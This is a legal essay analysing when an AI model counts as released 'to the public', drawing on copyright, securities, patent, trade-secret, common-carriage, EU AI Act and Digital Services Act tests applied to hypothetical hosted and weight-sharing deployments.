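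On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court that a chatbot can make an article available to the public, but that one answer is not enough. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that the article's way of expressing the news must be systematically recognisable in answers to related questions, to the point where people no longer need the original. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* also describes a test of repeated answers. Each answer appears in one user's private chat, so a court that looked for repetition would in effect be adding private chats together. The dolphin summary probably fails the test because it doesn't seem to keep the article's recognisable expression.

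The opinion bears only indirectly on release. It concerns whether Gemini makes a newspaper article available, not whether Google makes Gemini available, and it applies to a special right for press publishers. It is not binding, but Landauro and Foo (2026) note in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that the court follows most such opinions and should rule in the coming months. Szpunar's view of responsibility may be useful by analogy. He considers a provider responsible for infringing answers, even though users ask the questions, if the answers are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to prevent them.

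Legal scholars had raised the issue before the opinion. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that offering a model's outputs, especially through public interfaces, may trigger the right of communication to the public. On this view, an interface can be public even though each conversation is private.

Google has argued that its chatbot does not reach a "new public", according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. In EU law, a new public is an audience that the rightholder did not have in mind when it first allowed the communication. This idea would be awkward to apply to models. If a developer has already posted its weights online, a company that then sells private hosted instances might argue that it reaches nobody new. But many of its customers could not have run the model themselves, so in practice they are a new audience.

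### Cases A and B

None of the television cases was about an AI release rule, so applying them to one is an inference from their reasoning. Their exact rules don't fit because a hosted model's customers never see or hear the weights, which means the developer is not "performing" them in the sense of the Copyright Act. The table shows what would follow if a court borrowed each approach to decide whether a model was available "to the public".

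| Approach | Case A: 40 vetted organisations | Case B: a million customers, open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cablevision, if each customer has a separate copy of the weights | Private | Private |
| Cablevision, if customers share copies | Depends on how many people use each copy | Public |
| Aereo | Unclear | Public |
| EU communication to the public | Probably private if the group is small and closed | Public |

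Cablevision's rule would give strange results for hosted models. An ordinary chatbot session would be public because many customers use the same stored copy, but a dedicated deployment of the same model would be private, however many customers bought one. A provider could also exploit the rule fairly cheaply by storing a separate copy for each customer. A million copies of Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision would fill 405,000 terabytes, which would cost about $8 million at $20 a terabyte. Running all the copies at once would take $200 billion of chips, at about $200,000 per copy. The provider could avoid most of that expense by loading each copy onto shared chips only when its customer sent a request, but every customer would then have to wait for a large model to load.

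Under the Supreme Court's approach, if a million strangers can use the same model, it would make no difference that the developer had stored a million copies of it.

Case A is harder. The 40 organisations might have 400,000 staff, mostly strangers to one another, and the committee report behind the 1976 Act treated hotel guests and cable subscribers as parts of the public. The developer's vetting wouldn't necessarily help, because Breyer's valet example depends on the customers' relationship to the cars, not to the valet, and a confidentiality contract doesn't give a bank's staff a prior claim to the model. European law is probably more favourable to the developer, since the Court of Justice has contrasted the public with specific individuals who belong to a private group. But 400,000 users are far more than the patients in a dentist's waiting room.

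A fine-tuned model might count as private even under Aereo. If a developer uses a law firm's own memos to tune a version for that firm alone, the firm has some prior claim to what it gets back, a little like a driver collecting a car from a valet. But the claim covers only the memos, not the much larger underlying model.

### How far the analogy holds

The most obvious objection is that a broadcast is the same for everyone, while two customers of a model rarely see the same answer. The Supreme Court's definition of transmitting a performance to several people refers to "the same contemporaneously perceptible images and sounds". Customers may ask a model for different things, such as a contract or a poem, and even identical requests can produce different text. If the answers are what the developer supplies, each customer receives something unique, so the separate deliveries can't be counted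 together.

But a duty to publish safety tests when a model is released concerns the model, not any one answer. The tests measure what the model can do, which is much the same in every private instance with the same weights and safeguards. On this view, the model corresponds to the television programme. The objection in Cablevision to looking at the audience of the underlying work was that a television programme's potential audience is always everyone. That objection doesn't apply here, because a developer can limit a model's audience to 40 organisations or to its own staff. The analogy weakens as the instances become less alike. For example, a court would have good reason not to count customers of Claude Fable 5 as an audience for Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

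A second difficulty is that the Transmit Clause expressly covers people who receive a performance in separate places and at different times, and Breyer relied on those words. A promise about "publicly released" models, or a rule about services offered "to the public", may have no such wording. A developer could argue that when lawmakers want separate dealings to count together, they say so. The other side could reply that "public" ordinarily describes a product that anyone can buy, even without such wording.

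The rule's purpose matters too, since Breyer read the clause in light of what Congress wanted to regulate. If a release rule exists to inform people of a model's risks before many of them can use it, a million private instances defeat that purpose as much as one shared website would. If it exists because nobody can recall weights once they are online, Case B doesn't raise that problem, and calling it public would extend the rule beyond its purpose.

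Aereo's comparison with cable also depended on how little customers noticed. A user of an ordinary chatbot doesn't know which stored copy of the weights produced a reply, and wouldn't care. A bank that pays for a dedicated deployment may care a great deal, because it wants its data kept apart from other customers' and enough capacity at busy times. Chin's charge that the separate equipment was a sham would fail against such a deployment. The majority's reasoning would be somewhat weaker too, but the bank's reasons for wanting its own copy don't affect how many strangers can get the same model.

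## Legal tests that ask who may get access

In copyright law, a service with many unrelated customers usually counts as serving the public. Courts in several other fields give less weight to the number of people. They have treated a single person as the public because she received something without conditions, and a business with many customers as private because it could choose each of them. The results for Cases A, B and C below are inferences, since these courts were ruling on company shares, corsets and taxi radios.

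### Shares for "key employees"

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which means disclosing detailed information about its business and finances. The Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales "not involving any public offering" but does not define the phrase. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company's workers could count as the public.

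Between 1947 and 1951, Ralston Purina, an animal feed and cereal company with about 7,000 employees, sold nearly $2 million of unregistered shares to its employees. It told its managers to sell only to those who asked on their own initiative, and it called these buyers "key employees". It defined the term loosely enough to include anybody ambitious who sympathised with management. Those who responded included a bakeshop foreman, a stock clerk, a stenographer and a veterinarian, and the buyers lived in more than 50 towns.

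Two lower courts sided with the company. They relied on a 1938 decision in which a judge observed that offering shares to all red-headed men, or to everyone in Chicago, is as public as offering them to the whole world, because how the buyers are chosen has no sensible relation to the purpose of choosing them. Ralston Purina had a sensible purpose, which was to keep part of the ownership among its staff.

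The Supreme Court reversed and treated the company's motives as irrelevant. The Act exists to give investors the information they need, so an offer is private only if the people who receive it can "fend for themselves" without the Act's protection. Executives who already see the kind of information that registration would disclose may qualify. The company had to prove that its buyers had access to such information, and it did not.

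The SEC wanted the Court to go further and rule that an offer to a substantial number of people is never exempt. The Court refused because the Act applies to a public offering "whether to few or many", but it allowed the SEC to use a number when deciding which sales to investigate. In a footnote, it quoted the British judge Viscount Sumner, who thought that anything from two people to infinity could be the public, and perhaps even one person if he was meant to be the first of a series.

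In a release rule for AI, the published safety report takes the place of registration. Case A would then be private only if the 40 organisations already knew roughly what the report would contain. Vetting alone doesn't ensure this, because a developer may check a hospital's security thoroughly and still tell it nothing about how the model behaved in safety tests. If the developer shares its full test results with all 40 organisations, and they have staff who can understand the results, the developer has a good argument that Case A is private.

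Case B is plainly public, since many of the million customers know nothing about the model beyond the advertising. Case C is probably public too, because the developer would have to show that all 10,000 firms could fend for themselves. Holding the weights gives a firm an advantage over a hosted customer, since it can test the model however it likes, but a chain of bakeries would hardly know how to do that.

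### What the public already has

Patents cover only new inventions, so an invention that was already public before the application generally cannot be patented. Inventors who showed or sold their work too early therefore try to persuade courts that they did so privately, much as an AI developer might under a rule that depends on public release.

In 1855 Samuel Barnes made a stronger pair of corset steels for a friend who had complained that hers kept breaking, and in 1858 he made her another. She wore them for years and eventually married him. Barnes did not apply for a patent until 1866, when manufacturers were using his idea almost everywhere. At the time, a patent was void if the invention had been in public use, with the inventor's consent, for more than two years before the application.

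In *Egbert v. Lippmann*, decided in the term that began in 1881, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that one woman wearing corset steels under her clothes was a public use. The inventor, Barnes, had imposed no restriction or duty of secrecy, so she could have shown the steels to anyone or sold copies. The Court thought it made no difference that nobody could see them, and compared them to a spring hidden inside a watch. Under its test, a use is public if even one person uses the invention free of any restriction or duty of secrecy.

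Justice Samuel Miller dissented. He thought a use should be public only if other people could learn from it and copy the invention. If the use of this corset was public, he wrote, he was "at a loss to know the line between a private and a public use". The majority partly answered him by accepting that even a use in full view is not public if the inventor is testing the invention in good faith. California's SB 53 has a similar exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

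In Case A, the confidentiality contracts keep the use private. Case B becomes public with its first customer, unless the standard terms require customers to keep what they see secret, which would be an odd condition for a chatbot. Case C depends on the contract. A ban on passing on the weights restricts the firm but might still leave it free to tell a competitor everything it has learned about the model. If the contract also requires secrecy, Case C is private.

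In the US, selling an invention too long before applying for a patent can make the patent invalid, even if the buyer keeps the details secret. The Swiss company Helsinn developed a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy. Nearly two years before applying for a patent, it agreed to supply the drug to MGI Pharma, an American company, which promised to keep the details confidential. The companies announced the deal without disclosing the dose. When the drug maker Teva wanted to sell a generic version, it argued that the patent was invalid because the 0.25 mg dose had already been on sale.

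Under the current statute, an inventor cannot patent something that was already "in public use, on sale, or otherwise available to the public". In *Helsinn Healthcare S.A. v. Teva Pharm. USA, Inc* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a secret sale can count, although the last phrase could suggest that a sale must make the invention available to the public. Courts had counted secret sales under the previous statute, and the justices presumed that Congress kept this meaning when it reused the words "on sale". An invention is on sale once there is a commercial offer for it and it is ready for patenting. Mann's *Justices affirm ruling that secret sales of invention bar later patent* describes a long-standing rule against commercial exploitation before a patent, even if the sale reveals nothing. Without such a rule, an inventor could profit from an invention in secret for years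 and only then start the patent's fixed term.

Under this test, Cases A, B and C all count from the first sale, provided that the 40 organisations in Case A pay. California's "a third party" has a similar result, although SB 53 also covers access that a developer gives away. *Helsinn* is also a guide to how a court might have read the vetoed SB 1047, which covered commercial as well as public use. The developer of a model sold in confidence could have argued that "commercial" meant something like commercial and open. After *Helsinn*, that argument would have been weak, because the bill listed commercial use separately.

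Patent law also has a test for documents, and it fits published weights better. Carol Klopfenstein and John Brent found that putting soy fibre through an extruder twice made it better at lowering cholesterol. According to the Federal Circuit's *In re Klopfenstein* (2004), they and a colleague presented the work in October 1998 as 14 slides pasted onto poster boards at a meeting of cereal chemists. The poster stayed up for two and a half days, and later went up at a university for less than a day. The presenters gave out no copies, no library indexed the poster, and it had no notice against copying.

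The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that the poster was a printed publication, so the inventors could not have their patent. The main question was whether the document was "publicly accessible" to people interested in the subject, which is possible even if nobody has distributed or indexed it. The judges considered how long the poster had been up, how expert its audience was, how easy it was to copy, and whether the presenters could reasonably expect that nobody would copy it. They did not need to know how many chemists had stopped to read it. Each case is decided on its own facts. Under a later decision published on the website of the USPTO, the American patent office, whoever says a document was public must prove it. In securities law, by contrast, the seller must prove that an offer was private.

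If the document is the file of weights, the customers in Cases A and B have never seen it. The 10,000 firms in Case C have seen it, but they promised the developer not to pass it on, and the developer can reasonably expect most of them to comply. The weights are accessible in this sense only in Case D, which is also the result under the export-control test for "published" technology.

### Seeing a machine and taking it apart

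European patent law distinguishes more carefully between what a customer can use and what a customer can find out. *The concept of "the public"*, a chapter in the European Patent Office's digest of its own decisions, treats information as public if a single member of the public could access and understand it and had no duty of secrecy. The chapter adds that selling an object to one such customer is enough, even if the customer builds it into a confidential prototype.

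Ownership doesn't matter either. The EPO's *Public prior use occurred* includes the example of a weighing system that a company only leased. Installing it at the customer's premises and training staff there to use it still made its features available to the public. By analogy, a developer could not argue that a firm in Case C was not a member of the public just because it had rented its copy of the weights.

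If visitors can look at a machine in a factory but cannot open it, the EPO's *General principles* treat as public what an expert could learn from the outside, but not features that could be found only by dismantling the machine. In contrast, a board decision quoted in Just Patent Law (2016) held that selling a program could make its method public even though users did not know which steps it carried out. The board reasoned that a buyer could run the program line by line and find out.

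A hosted model is like the machine behind glass. A customer in Case B can send it questions and study the answers but cannot follow the calculation or inspect the weights, so the model's visible behaviour would be public but its weights would not. A firm in Case C is like the buyer of the program. It could examine everything, so only the secrecy clause in its contract keeps the contents from being public.

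The European Patent Office's highest board, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, returned to this subject in *G 0001/23* (2025). The case concerned a Mitsui Chemicals patent application for a material that seals solar cells. Anyone could already buy a similar polymer, but making an exact copy from raw ingredients was difficult. Under a 1992 opinion, a product's composition was public only if an expert could analyse and reproduce it. On one reading of that opinion, the polymer had to be disregarded even though it was on general sale.

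The Enlarged Board called this result absurd, according to Boult Wade Tennant's *G1/23 decision published*. It reasoned that an expert can "reproduce" a product on the market by buying more of it. The public therefore gets whatever an expert could learn by analysing the product. Withdrawing the product later does not change this, because the public cannot lose knowledge it could once have obtained. By that reasoning, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline for almost three weeks in June 2026, would count as publicly available from its launch, not from its return.

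CMS's *EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal's decision G1/23* (2025) points out two limits. Features that nobody can analyse may remain hidden, and a sale that is not public does not count, the opposite of the result in *Helsinn*. Case A is therefore private in Europe, and so is Case C if the contracts require secrecy. The board also left open whether something counts as public if discovering it would take unreasonable effort. This could matter a great deal for Case B, because distillation from a hosted model's answers can recover some of its abilities, but at considerable expense. It is hard to say whether the public already has abilities that are so expensive to extract.

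### Secrets with many holders

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known or easy to discover by proper means, provided the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Trade-secret law exists partly to let companies share valuable information with suppliers and customers without losing it.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered health and safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The Court held that such data could be the company's property, and that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to protect it. Disclosing it under an obligation of confidence does not have that effect, and there is no maximum number of people who can receive it on those terms.

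The weights in Case A are therefore secret. So are those in Case B, because the developer can serve a million people without showing any of them the weights, much as Coca-Cola sells its drink everywhere and keeps the recipe secret. But trade-secret law generally allows people to study a product they obtained honestly, so a developer that wants to stop distillation mostly has to rely on its terms of service.

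Ten thousand copies in Case C could also remain secret, but the number makes it harder to show that the measures were reasonable. A court would probably expect more than a signed contract, such as limits on which staff can open the file and a way to trace a leaked copy to its source. If one firm leaks the weights and they spread widely online, the developer can sue that firm, but the information may no longer be secret.

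These results can't be carried over directly to a release rule, because proving that a model's weights are a trade secret doesn't show whether the model is public. A developer can keep the weights secret while selling access to everyone, just as a company can keep a recipe secret while selling the drink in every shop. SB 53 allows for this, since it requires a developer to report on a model it has deployed but lets it remove trade secrets from the report.

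### Serving all comers

Railways, ferries and telephone companies are traditionally "common carriers", which must accept customers without unreasonable discrimination and often need approval for their prices. Private carriers, which work under contract for customers they choose, have far fewer duties. Courts therefore had to decide when a business that doesn't serve everyone is still open to the public.

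The leading American test came from a dispute about two-way radio. In the mid-1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set aside frequencies for the first cellular telephone systems and for private radio services, such as those taxi companies use to direct their drivers. It also created a new kind of business that would run radio systems for paying clients. The FCC decided that these operators would not be common carriers. An association of state regulators challenged that decision in the D.C. Circuit in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), usually known as *NARUC*.

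The court distinguished common carriers from private ones by how they dealt with customers. A common carrier offers its service to everyone it is suited to serve. A carrier is private if it makes "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal". The court could not use size to tell them apart, because a common carrier may offer a service that only a small part of the population can use, and a private carrier may have a large clientele.

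A common carrier may still turn people away because it is full or they want something it doesn't normally provide. A carrier can be common without a legal duty to accept everyone, as long as it does so in practice. Making a profit is not enough to make a carrier common, since private contract carriers do that too.

The court treated the radio operators as private rather than common carriers. The FCC's rules did not require them to take every applicant, and the court expected them to sign fairly long contracts with a stable group of clients. An operator would probably want to choose clients whose busy hours and ways of working suited the others on the system. No such operator existed yet, so this was a prediction, and the court left the classification open to challenge if experience proved it wrong. It also told the FCC that the agency could not choose the classification itself, because a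 system is a common carrier "by virtue of its functions".

The test is meant to decide who owes the public equal service. The court traced it to an old bargain in which a carrier that sought the public's business accepted a special responsibility. Whether AI companies should have such duties is a separate question. If the test is used only to decide what is public, Case A is private because the developer considers each organisation separately, and Case B is public because anyone who accepts the standard terms can join. Usage rules that ban, for example, work on biological weapons would not change this, because the developer is refusing a type of business, as a ferry might refuse explosives.

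Case C is private if the developer bargained with each of its 10,000 firms over price, security and permitted uses. It is public in this sense if any registered firm could sign the same form and receive a copy, even though the contract forbids redistribution and the weights may still be a trade secret.

*NARUC* also helps classify the invitation system that starts with 40 chosen organisations and ends by approving every applicant within an hour. By then the developer's practice would be to serve everyone, so the service would be public even if the developer still called it a preview. It would be hard to say exactly when the service became public, because the test depends on a pattern of decisions.

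A developer might try to stay private by giving every customer different terms. Bargaining with a million people used to be too expensive, but software could now negotiate a price with each of them. A court would probably treat the service as public anyway if nobody was refused, because a shop where customers haggle is still open to the public. *NARUC* gives the developer some support, though, because its definition of a private carrier mentions the terms of dealing as well as the choice of customers.

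### Why the answers differ

The table compares the tests. For the two tests that concern information, it treats the weights as the information in question.

| Test | What it protects | Case A: 40 vetted, hosted | Case B: a million, hosted | Case C: weights for 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ralston Purina*: can the recipients fend for themselves? | Investors who lack information | Private if all 40 are well informed | Public | Probably public |
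| *Egbert*: does anyone have it without restriction or secrecy? | Inventions the public already uses | Private | Public | Private if the contract requires secrecy |
| *Helsinn*: has there been a commercial sale? | The limited term of patents | Counts if they pay | Counts | Counts |
| *Klopfenstein*: could interested people get at the document? | Knowledge the public already has | Private | Private | Private |
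| EPO: could one person without a duty of secrecy learn it? | Knowledge the public already has | Private | Behaviour public, weights not | Private if the contract requires secrecy |
| Trade secrets: did the owner keep control? | Valuable confidences | Secret | Secret | Secret, if the safeguards are reasonable |
| *NARUC*: does the business serve all comers? | Equal service | Private | Public | Depends on how the firms got in |

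The tests disagree because "public" serves a different purpose in each field. Ralston Purina's stock clerk counted as a member of the public, while the EPO's *A limited circle of people* reports that a company's staff normally do not. The clerk was about to risk his savings on a company whose finances he couldn't see, even as an employee. A patent office checks whether information has become available outside the company, and information shared only among colleagues has not.

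A duty to publish a safety report most resembles securities registration, since both require a seller to disclose what outsiders need to know. But the people who need the information are different, because someone who buys bad shares loses their own money, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, and most of the victims would probably not be customers. If a chemical company in Case A knows everything about the model's dangers, that knowledge does not protect the town next to its factory.

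Applied strictly, *Ralston Purina* would excuse a secret sale to the best-informed customers, who may also be the ones most able to misuse the model. A developer could reply that vetting protects the town by choosing customers who are unlikely to do harm. That is a fair argument for giving those customers a model with fewer safeguards, but a weaker one for withholding the test results from everyone else, because researchers and officials need them to check the developer's judgement. It would be better to use *Ralston Purina* to ask whether the people the rule protects, whoever they are, already have the information. In Case A, most of them do not have it.

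Rules against the spread of weights are closer to patent law, because in both fields a disclosure is hard to undo. The European distinction between looking at a machine and taking it apart is useful for these rules. Under it, Case B is private however many customers it has. Case C is also private, but only while 10,000 firms keep their promises. A patent office can worry less than a regulator about a broken promise, because the main loser when a secret invention leaks is usually the inventor.

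Few release rules aim at equal service, although the question came up in June 2026, when the American government approved Mythos 5 for some organisations before the public could use Fable 5 again. The common-carriage test still comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a public service, and it would be a sensible default for a promise about "public release" that doesn't define the term. A court applying a disclosure rule would have reason to go further, and could treat even the 40 organisations in Case A as the public if the developer had told them too little.

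## Legal tests that count users or add up private dealings

Common-carriage law depends on how a business chooses its customers and depends little on how many it has. Other laws use counts, and some add together dealings that are private individually. Such a law needs a unit to count, a period to count over and someone to do the counting, and people look for ways to get around all three. The closest parallel to private instances is in the EU's AI Act, which uses a count of business customers.

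### Ten thousand business users

Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Or the European Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when making this decision.

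Most of these criteria concern features of the model itself, such as its size and benchmark results. The last two, as worded in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, concern its users. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market "due to its reach", which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered businesses based in the EU have been given access to the model. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

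The presumption settles only criterion (f), so a model isn't designated automatically when the 10,000th business signs up. The Commission still has to decide, and it can also find a high impact below that number. Under Article 52, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, a provider with objective, detailed and new reasons can later ask the Commission to reassess a designation. The Commission can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, without a new law.

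Private instances count like any others, so 10,000 confidential contracts, each for a separate instance, add up to 10,000 business users. The test sets no time limit for the count, and the words "has been made available" suggest a running total that includes former customers. In copyright law, the Court of Justice similarly added together successive readers of one e-book.

It is less clear what counts as one registered user. "Registered" presumably means having an account, but the criterion does not specify with whom. A multinational with 60 subsidiaries might have one account or 60. If a developer posts weights for anonymous download, 100,000 European firms could be running the model without any of them being a registered user.

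It is also debatable whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, which suggests that a weak model cannot pose one, however popular it is. But recital 111 treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 refers to an equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) conclude that using reach is legally feasible, though they accept that reach alone would not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Their study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is mostly about bias. A model that slants its answers about AI regulation, for example, might barely affect any one user but could shift public opinion across millions of conversations.

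The Commission does not appear to have designated a model because of its reach yet. The largest models already qualify through their computing power, so reach would matter mainly for a smaller model that sold very well.

The Commission would also need user counts. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company that makes a model available, even one it didn't develop, should report each month how many people in the EU sent the model more than a handful of requests. The authority would then add up the reports for each model. Companies that offer a model privately to their own staff would be included if they had enough users. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. They reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using, and download figures because a download doesn't show how many people use the copy.

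### Share offerings and shareholders

American securities law has long dealt with companies that split one large sale into several small ones. Under *Ralston Purina*, an offering is private only if its buyers can fend for themselves, so a company might sell to well-informed buyers in one offering and to everyone else in another. The SEC can "integrate" the offerings, which means testing them as one. For decades it considered whether the sales were part of a single financing plan, involved the same class of security, took place at about the same time, brought in the same type of payment and had the same general purpose.

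Rule 152, which the SEC rewrote in 2020, is easier on companies. A company must show that each offering is either registered or exempt in its own right. Offerings more than 30 days apart generally don't count together, unless the company uses the gap as part of a scheme to evade registration.

A separate limit partly closes the gap. Under Rule 506(b), a common exemption for private sales, a company can sell to at most 35 buyers in any 90 days, not counting accredited investors (broadly, institutions and people with high incomes or substantial wealth). Suppose it sells shares to 30 non-accredited buyers in an offering that ends on January 10, and to 30 more in an offering that opens on February 15 and closes that month. Rule 152 treats the two offerings as separate, but the company has still broken the limit because it sold to 60 non-accredited buyers within 90 days.

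An AI developer could copy the tactic with a series of short previews, each for 40 new customers. A 30-day rule would combine previews three weeks apart but not those five weeks apart, even if every customer kept access throughout. For a hosted service, counting everyone who has access on a given day makes more sense.

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to register a class of its shares, and start publishing regular reports, if the class has enough holders of record on the last day of the company's financial year. The threshold is 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors. The company counts the names on its own list of shareholders and has 120 days after the year ends to register. The rule applies even if the company sold every share privately and no single sale came near the limit.

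The test counts names on the share register, so a fund with 900 investors usually counts as one holder, as does a broker that holds shares for thousands of clients. In January 2011, when the limit was 500 holders of any kind, Goldman Sachs arranged for clients to invest in Facebook through a single vehicle. SEC rules count the investors behind such a vehicle if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the vehicle's main purpose is to avoid section 12(g). That is hard to show when the vehicle also saves paperwork. Companies can also stay under the limit by restricting resale of their shares, and most shares that employees receive as pay don't count.

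### Forty-five million users in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, has one test for openness and another that counts users. The openness test helps decide which services are "online platforms", meaning services that store what their users provide and disseminate it to the public. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines dissemination to the public as making information available "to a potentially unlimited number of third parties".

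Recital 14 of the DSA applies this to services that people have to join. According to Prighter's *Recital 14*, information is public only if the service admits people automatically, "without a human decision or selection of whom to grant access". Information shared in a 12-member group that automatically lets anyone in is therefore public, but not information shared in a 50,000-member group where an administrator approved each person. Private messages fall outside the definition because the sender chooses who gets them.

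This test is useful for a developer whose invitation system gradually stops rejecting people, because it gives a fairly definite date, when staff stop choosing whom to admit. It is less helpful when software chooses. An automatic screen that refuses half of all applicants involves no human decision, but it hardly makes the service available to everyone. The definition concerns information that users provide, not the service itself, so applying it to model access is an analogy.

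Platforms and search engines have the heaviest duties, such as assessing systemic risks and paying for independent audits, if they average at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU. That is about 10% of the EU's population, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The duties begin only after the Commission designates the service.

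Search engines are the better comparison for private instances, since a search engine doesn't have to disseminate anything to the public. Each user gets a page of results that nobody else sees, and the law adds all these users together. A person counts as an active recipient once they have submitted a query and seen information the engine has indexed.

According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), the provider must calculate and publish its average number of monthly active recipients over the past six months, and update it at least every six months. It should count a person with a phone and a laptop once where it can, but the DSA gives it no permission to track people for this purpose. It may leave out bots if it can identify them. If the Commission doubts the figure, it can use other data after hearing from the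 provider. A recipient can be "any natural or legal person", as the DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* notes, so it isn't obvious whether a firm with 400 staff is one recipient or 400.

The count also applies to each service separately, according to Prighter's *Recital 77*. Suppose 50 companies built search chatbots on the same model, and each had a million users in the EU. The model would have 50 million users, but each chatbot would be far below the threshold. Röttger and colleagues' method would add up the users of all 50 chatbots, because the AI Act regulates the model.

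On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), with the extra duties due to apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that can both respond to prompts and search the web. The Commission designated ChatGPT even though conversations with it are private by default.

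OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, it reports about 185.6 million of them a month for the six months to September 30, 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the status of ordinary chat without web search remains unsettled. They suggest that the Commission could still bring ordinary chat under the DSA as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

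Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would count every ChatGPT user, because the model itself triggers searches, which it did for about 46% of prompts by one estimate. That seems reasonable for people whose questions sometimes lead to a search. They also argue that a model answering from memory does much the same thing as an index, but this is harder to fit to a definition that refers to indexed information. They accept that users' prompts are not disseminated to the public, whereas most custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and can share) are.

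Providers can try to stay outside the DSA's stricter categories by making the public part of a service look minor. A newspaper's comment section doesn't make the newspaper an online platform, because it is only a minor feature. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) withholds this exception if the company attached the feature to another service to get round the rules. Under the Act, a cloud company that only supplies the infrastructure for someone else's website does not itself disseminate the site's content to the public. By analogy, a developer that only supplied the model behind another company's chatbot could argue that the chatbot's users were not its own.

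### Councillors who talk one at a time

Open-meeting laws add up private dealings only if the dealings are connected. California's Brown Act, passed in 1953, requires city councils and other local bodies to do their business in public. Outside a public meeting, a majority of members may not use "a series of communications of any kind", directly or through intermediaries, to discuss or decide a matter within the body's responsibility.

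On a council of five, a majority is three. If Ana phones Ben about a planning application, the call is legal because only two members take part. If Ben then phones Carla about it, three members have taken part and the two calls together break the law, even though no more than two people ever spoke at once. The law is also broken if an aide phones the members in turn and tells each what the others think. In *Stockton Newspapers* (1985), a California appeals court held that a series of phone calls between a public agency's lawyer and its individual members could amount to a meeting.

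The test counts the members who have taken part in discussing a particular matter. The Act sets no time limit on the series of conversations, and nobody keeps a tally, so a court has to reconstruct them if a prosecutor or a resident sues. Members can comply by discussing a matter with only one colleague, provided that colleague doesn't discuss it with anyone else on the council. Staff may also brief all five members separately, as long as they don't pass on one member's comments or position to another.

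A developer that supplies many private instances is more like the staff member giving separate briefings. Each customer gets the same model but doesn't learn what the others said to it. A rule modelled on the Brown Act would therefore treat a million private instances as a million separate dealings. It would cover a group of firms that each bought an instance and pooled the results. That is a sensible aim for a rule against secret cooperation, but links between customers matter much less for a rule about public access.

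### A developer with 9,000 business customers

Suppose a developer trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations, so that the Commission would have to rely on Annex XIII to designate it. The developer has 9,000 registered business customers, all established in the EU, and each has a private hosted instance. Most use the model only for their own staff, but 310 pass it on in some form:

- Fifty resell plain access to the model, to 40 businesses each. Of these 2,000 accounts, 1,200 duplicate businesses already in the count, so only 800 businesses are new.
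- Another 250 build the model into office software and sell it to 40 businesses each. These 10,000 accounts add 9,000 new businesses.
- Ten run public chatbots, with 600,000 users a month each.

Suppose also that 1,500 customers have closed their accounts since launch, and that every business in the count has 30 staff who use the model each month.

| What is counted | Number | At least 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
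| Current direct customers | 9,000 | No |
| Direct customers since launch | 10,500 | Yes |
| Current direct customers and clients of plain resellers, each business once | 9,800 | No |
| The same, without removing duplicates | 11,000 | Yes |
| Current direct customers and all businesses supplied through others, each business once | 18,800 | Yes |
| People who use the model in a month | About 6.6 million | Not the unit in criterion (f) |

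The developer's best argument is that "registered" means registered with the developer, since those are the only businesses it can reliably count. That reading would make the threshold easy to avoid. A developer with 30,000 customers could move most of them to a dozen resellers and report a few thousand, much as a company can reduce its shareholder count by putting investors in a fund. Criterion (f) does not specify who must make the model available, so the Commission would have good grounds for including clients of the plain resellers. The 9,000 software clients are harder to include, because they receive a product that contains the model and may not know which model it is. Criterion (g), the number of end-users, suits them better.

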